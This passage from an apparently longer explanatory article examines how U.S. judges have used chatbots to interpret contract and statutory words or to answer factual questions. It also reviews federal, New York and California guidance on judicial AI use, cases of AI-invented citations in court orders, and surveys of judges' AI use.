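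The majority had also gone outside the record. Shanker cited a Department of Energy web page on shade and American Kennel Club pages on dogs' coats and on barking, though he said that he didn't rely on them and that a trial might have debunked them. The disclaimer was wise, because he misapplied the department's figure. The department says that the air under trees can be up to 25°F cooler than the air above nearby blacktop, and he reasoned from this that Ross's car might have been only 73°F inside. But the department was comparing outdoor temperatures, and a parked car traps heat, as an expert witness could easily have pointed out.

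Shanker, however, used outside material to show that doubt was possible, which favored the defendant, while Deahl used it to support the defendant's conviction, and she had no opportunity to reply. That did little harm in a dissent that would have come out the same way without it. But it would be unsound as a general method, because a judge who let a chatbot fill a gap in the prosecution's case would be convicting someone on untested evidence.

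Scher argues that even a question about a word may be an improper *ex parte* contact, but draws on precedents that fit factual questions better. A West Virginia judge telephoned a medical center during a dispute over an insurance payment to an injured infant. The judge said the call was meant to speed things up, but the state's highest court held that good intentions were no excuse. A Tennessee judge asked a university department director about the job responsibilities of rehabilitation counselors. The state's Supreme Court held that the director was not an "expert on the law", whom judges may consult if they let the parties respond. Both judges contacted people, however, and the idea that the same rules cover software is Scher's own and untested.

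More accurate models would resolve Volokh's objection but not the ethical one, because the rule against independent research applies even when the answers are correct. In Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026), the lawyer Ronald Sandgrund describes asking chatbots for nearly three years about Wilderness Frisbee, an obscure game that he believes has only one published source. The answers grew steadily more fictional until June 2026, when three leading models all got it right. He admits that this was one amateur's test, but the result fits the general improvement in the models.

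### Counting the followers

Ehrlich reported in *AI in the courts* (August 2025) that he had found only two cases in which judges had openly relied on generative AI in their legal analysis, *Snell* and *Ross*. His count omits *Deleon*, so he may have missed others. In later work, the only judicial uses Scher describes are Newsom's two opinions. *Generative Misinterpretation* also uses them as its examples, and Sandgrund discussed the same two in August 2026. If another judge has published a chatbot's definition of a word since then, it has attracted little notice.

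Newsom is therefore the only judge known to have used a chatbot for the purpose he proposed. Deahl endorsed most of Newsom's discussion but used ChatGPT on a question of fact, and Shanker used it to rebut Deahl. Of these uses, only Shanker's, in a footnote, appears in an opinion of the court, and he included it as a reason for caution. Howard approved of the experiments but did not run one.

No judge appears to have rejected Newsom's proposal by name. The bluntest refusals to rely on ChatGPT came from federal judges in New York, in disputes over legal fees. As Ehrlich recounts, a law firm seeking its fees in special-education cases had asked ChatGPT what lawyers in such cases should charge. One judge found the result "utterly and unusually unpersuasive". In April 2024, a month before *Snell*, another found nothing of evidentiary value in 14 pages of answers. Market rates are facts, and the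 firm stood to gain from the answer, so these rulings are a stronger argument against Deahl's use of ChatGPT than against Newsom's.

Judge Edith Jones of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, gave a broader warning in February 2026. She was reviewing an election-law ruling by a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI as an aid in a Texas election-law case, though she was not certain that it was the same case. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), she wrote that the public must not come to think that federal judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". Newsom, who had rejected robot judges himself, could have agreed with her warning.

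When other judges talk about AI, they often mean using it to draft. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* describes an experiment by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas. He timed himself writing a 130-page ruling in the traditional way and, after releasing it, had an AI tool draft a ruling from the public court filings. A judge could find AI very useful for drafting and still have no interest in a chatbot's interpretation of a word such as "landscaping".

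Published opinions also show only what judges choose to disclose. Surveys suggest that most federal judges use AI tools in some way, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, but they don't measure how many judges ask about the meaning of words. Nobody can count the cases in which a judge asks a chatbot about a word and then cites only a dictionary. This possibility worries Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, who fears in *The invisible co-judge* that AI could silently change judges' reasoning. It should worry Newsom's supporters too, because most of his safeguards depend on judges publishing what they asked.

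Law schools have shown more interest in the idea than courts have. In the fall of 2025, Deahl and Oliver Roberts taught a one-credit course on judges' use and misuse of AI at the law school of Washington University in St. Louis. The two then led AI training for all the judges on Deahl's court, as the school announced in January 2026. A copy of Deahl's Wikipedia entry, hosted on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists a similar course at the University of Chicago for the fall of 2026. A spring 2026 syllabus at George Mason University assigned *Deleon* and *Ross* together.

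Newsom has kept developing the idea outside his judicial opinions. In 2026 he and his chief law clerk, Alana Frederick, published "Meaning, Understanding, and Contextual Textualism", which Sandgrund summarizes. The paper distinguishes the ordinary meaning of words from how ordinary people understand them in context. In one example, a railway requires tickets for animals, and a teacher boards with a basket of live snails. Snails are animals, but few passengers would expect to buy tickets for them. Newsom and Frederick think LLMs may offer insight into this kind of understanding. A judge who used an LLM this way would have to describe the context in the prompt and choose which details to include, and Deahl and Shanker made those choices differently.

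## What does official guidance say about judges using generative AI?

Court authorities in the United States generally let judges use generative AI, as long as the judges check its output and decide the case themselves. New York's and California's rules for judges don't mention ordinary meaning, and neither does the most detailed public account of the federal guidance. Judges who want to try Newsom's method therefore have to work out from general rules whether it is allowed.

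### How the federal guidance came to light

On July 31, 2025, the federal judiciary sent interim guidance on AI to all its judges and staff but did not publish the text. Three months later, the public learned roughly what was in it because two trial judges had made mistakes in their orders.

On June 30, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case involving the company CorMedix. Senator Grassley (2025), the Iowa Republican who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, later wrote to Neals setting out the defense lawyers' complaints. They alleged that the opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they had never made, quoted passages that were not in the cited decisions, and misstated the outcomes of some cases. Three weeks after that opinion, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in schools. The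 Washington Times (2025) reported that his order included made-up statutory text and named people as litigants who were not parties to the case.

Both judges withdrew their orders but did not confirm that AI was involved until Grassley wrote to them in October. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission, violating his chambers' ban on generative AI and the school's rules. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to compile information from the docket, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Wingate's chambers had no rules about generative AI. Neither draft got the usual review, so Neals's ban did not stop the intern's draft from going out.

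Wingate now requires a second, independent review of every draft and a printed copy of every case it cites, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Neals put his ban in writing, to apply until the judiciary adopts permanent rules.

Grassley's inquiry also produced a letter from Robert Conrad, who directs the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. FedScoop's *Interim AI guidance for US courts aims for experimentation with guardrails* reports that the judiciary declined to share the guidance, so Conrad's letter is the best evidence of its contents.

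According to that letter from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance allows judges to use and experiment with AI tools. It cautions them against delegating "core judicial functions", such as deciding cases, and recommends "extreme caution" when they use AI on novel legal questions. Judges and staff should independently verify everything an AI tool produces, and they are accountable for any work they do with its help. They should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. All of this, including the verification, is advice, except for the reminder about accountability.

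Newsom would agree with the warning about delegation. The advice on novel questions is harder to reconcile with his proposal. He turned to ChatGPT when dictionaries did not settle what "landscaping" meant, and a judge has little use for a chatbot on questions that earlier cases have already answered.

The guidance was still interim in September 2026, when Judge Sidney Thomas, who leads the judiciary's AI task force, described the group's progress. Its 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the 2025 guidance. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, adds that the task force expected to produce more within a year. Thomas's examples of AI in the courts were mostly clerical. The Ninth Circuit uses it to turn handwritten filings into readable text, and three appeals courts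 use it to check whether filings meet procedural requirements.

In March 2026 the Judicial Conference (2026), the federal courts' policymaking body, elected Newsom to a four-year term on the board of the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges. His experiments with language models evidently did not count against him, though his election doesn't amount to approval of his method.

Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that a separate, prominent effort to write AI rules has stalled and that officials are moving toward shelving it. This is probably proposed Rule 707, which concerns machine-generated opinions that parties offer as evidence without an expert witness. The rule would not govern a judge's own questions to a chatbot. For now, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own policy on using AI, as Judge Rodriguez of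 Texas explained in Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026).

### New York's rules and California's advice

New York went further than the federal courts and made its rules binding. The interim policy, which accompanies the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), covers all the system's judges and employees whenever they do court work. They may use only approved AI products, and only after a training course. (The National Center for State Courts, which advises state courts, told Law360 in June 2026 that it knew of no state court system that requires AI training for judges. New York's policy does.)

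The approved list includes the free version of ChatGPT, but not Claude or Gemini. Nobody may upload a court filing to a public chatbot, even one that anyone can read at the courthouse, because a court might later seal the filing or its redactions might prove inadequate. Judges must review and correct what an AI tool produces, and they may not delegate their decisions to anyone or anything else.

The policy also includes a long explanation of how generative AI works, which is less favorable to Newsom's idea than the binding rules are. In it, the drafters call general-purpose AI programs "not suitable for legal writing and legal research" because the programs may invent citations and analysis. The drafters also warn that developers did not design these programs to give authoritative answers to factual questions.

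California took a softer approach to judges' use of AI in their core work. The Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains a rule and a standard, both in force since September 2025. Rule 10.430 requires every state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy for court staff, and for judges when they are not acting in their "adjudicative role". Standard 10.80 covers judges who use AI within that role, but it sets out only what they "should" do: keep confidential information out of public systems, take reasonable steps to verify the output and remove biased material, and consider disclosing their use of AI in anything they give the public. The standard doesn't list approved tools or warn against delegating decisions, though a comment notes that the state's code of judicial ethics still applies.

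The ABA Journal's *California's courts must adopt AI policies, judicial council says* notes that the task force behind these texts did not define "adjudicative role". Deciding what a word in an insurance policy means must fall within it, though. Newsom had a law clerk type his first question about landscaping. Oddly, in California the clerk would have to follow the court's mandatory policy, while a judge who typed the same question would have only the standard's advice.

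A California appeals court discussed the standard in March 2026, in a dispute over visits to a dog named Kyra. In its opinion, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, the court criticized a family court for relying on two fictitious precedents. One side's lawyer had cited them, and the other side's lawyer then included them in the proposed order that the family court approved. The appeals court said the standard appeared to cover only judges and staff who use AI themselves. It added that judges who don't use AI have just as much need to check lawyers' citations.

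### The three queries under these rules

None of these texts existed when Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and whether installing an in-ground trampoline qualified, or when Deahl asked whether a dog in a hot car would be harmed. Deahl's court system adopted an AI policy in July 2025, five months after *Ross*. A judge repeating these three queries today would face different obstacles with each.

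New York would allow a judge who had taken the training to use ChatGPT for all three, but not to repeat the questions on Gemini or Claude. Newsom considers trying several models an important safeguard. Microsoft's Copilot Chat is also approved, but it runs on an OpenAI model, as ChatGPT does, so agreement between the two would mean little. The federal guidance lets local courts decide which tools to approve.

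None of the judges' queries raises a confidentiality problem as worded, because they contain no names, docket numbers or court documents. Adding more context could create one. Arbel and Hoffman gave their models a whole loan agreement, but a New York judge could not upload Snell's insurance policy to ChatGPT if a party had filed it with the court, and would have to use a private system such as Copilot Chat.

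The advice to check AI output works best for citations, because a judge can look up whether a case exists. A judge could compare ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" with dictionaries, but those had left Newsom unsure. The trampoline answer is harder to verify, because a judge could check it only against their own view of the case. Deahl's answer is the easiest of the three to verify, because anyone can look up how quickly a parked car heats up. But looking it up would take him further into the independent factual research that the American Bar Association's Rule 2.9 forbids.

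Asking for a definition, like opening a dictionary, delegates nothing. The other two questions to ChatGPT come closer to delegation, because each was about the very issue that divided the parties. Whether that is acceptable may depend on a policy's exact wording. The D.C. Courts' policy, which Murph describes in *Guardrails First* (2026), forbids users to delegate decisions but allows AI tools to "support (or aid) decision making". That wording could allow what Deahl did. Judge Howard, who co-chairs the court system's AI task force, had already concluded in *Ross* that neither of his colleagues delegated the decision. New York's judges must ensure that AI tools are "never actually engaged in the decision-making tasks" that belong to them. Asking whether a trampoline counts as landscaping looks a lot like such a task, even if the judge then disregards the answer.

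Both Newsom and Deahl disclosed more than these texts require. Federal and California judges need only consider disclosing AI use. California's mandatory disclosure rule for other court work applies only when AI has generated all of something a court gives the public, so it would not cover an opinion that quotes a chatbot. New York's interim policy does not address disclosing AI use, though the state's Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) has since attached separate ethical recommendations for judges to its annual report. Under the interim policy alone, a judge could ask ChatGPT what "landscaping" means and consider the answer without disclosing it.

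### What judges report doing

Judges need not disclose their use of AI, so researchers have to ask them. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of a random sample of 502 of the country's 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. The questionnaire went out by email in December 2025, and 112 judges replied. Judge Rodriguez is a co-author of the paper.

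Some 62% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one weekly or daily. They preferred products made for lawyers. About 38% had used the AI features of the legal database Westlaw, compared with 29% for ChatGPT and 15% for Gemini. Only one judge had used Claude for work. Another complained that the judiciary's approved tools were "basically nil".

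The most common task was legal research, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 16%. Five judges used AI to inform decisions. Two used it to make decisions, which the federal guidance warns against, although the questionnaire didn't define making a decision with AI. It also had no question about using AI to find the meaning of words. In the written answers, the use closest to Newsom's was by a judge who consults AI on word choice and grammar while editing. Others mentioned looking up facts, which is closer to what Deahl did.

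The low response rate limits what these figures can show. Judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to answer, and some users may have preferred not to admit it. Law360 took the survey to mean that more than half of all federal judges are at least experimenting with AI, but the 69 judges who reported using it are only 14% of those who received the questionnaire. Fifteen judges also gave inconsistent answers, reporting that they used AI tools and then ticking "I don't use AI in my work". Only six appeals judges replied, so the survey is almost no help in estimating how many of Newsom's fellow appeals judges use chatbots.

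The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on hour-long interviews with 13 state and federal judges in October and November 2025. All 13 were early adopters, so their answers can't show how common AI use is. They valued it mainly for saving time, and their worries included invented cases, privacy and the loss of skills among young lawyers. All of them thought judges must remain "the deciders".

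Judges agree much less about what their staff may do. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third permitted or encouraged AI use in chambers, 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it, and 24% had no official policy. Two judges with formal bans still allowed some use, one for legal research on Westlaw and the other for general information. A strict ban would have prohibited the law clerk from typing Newsom's question about landscaping into a language model.
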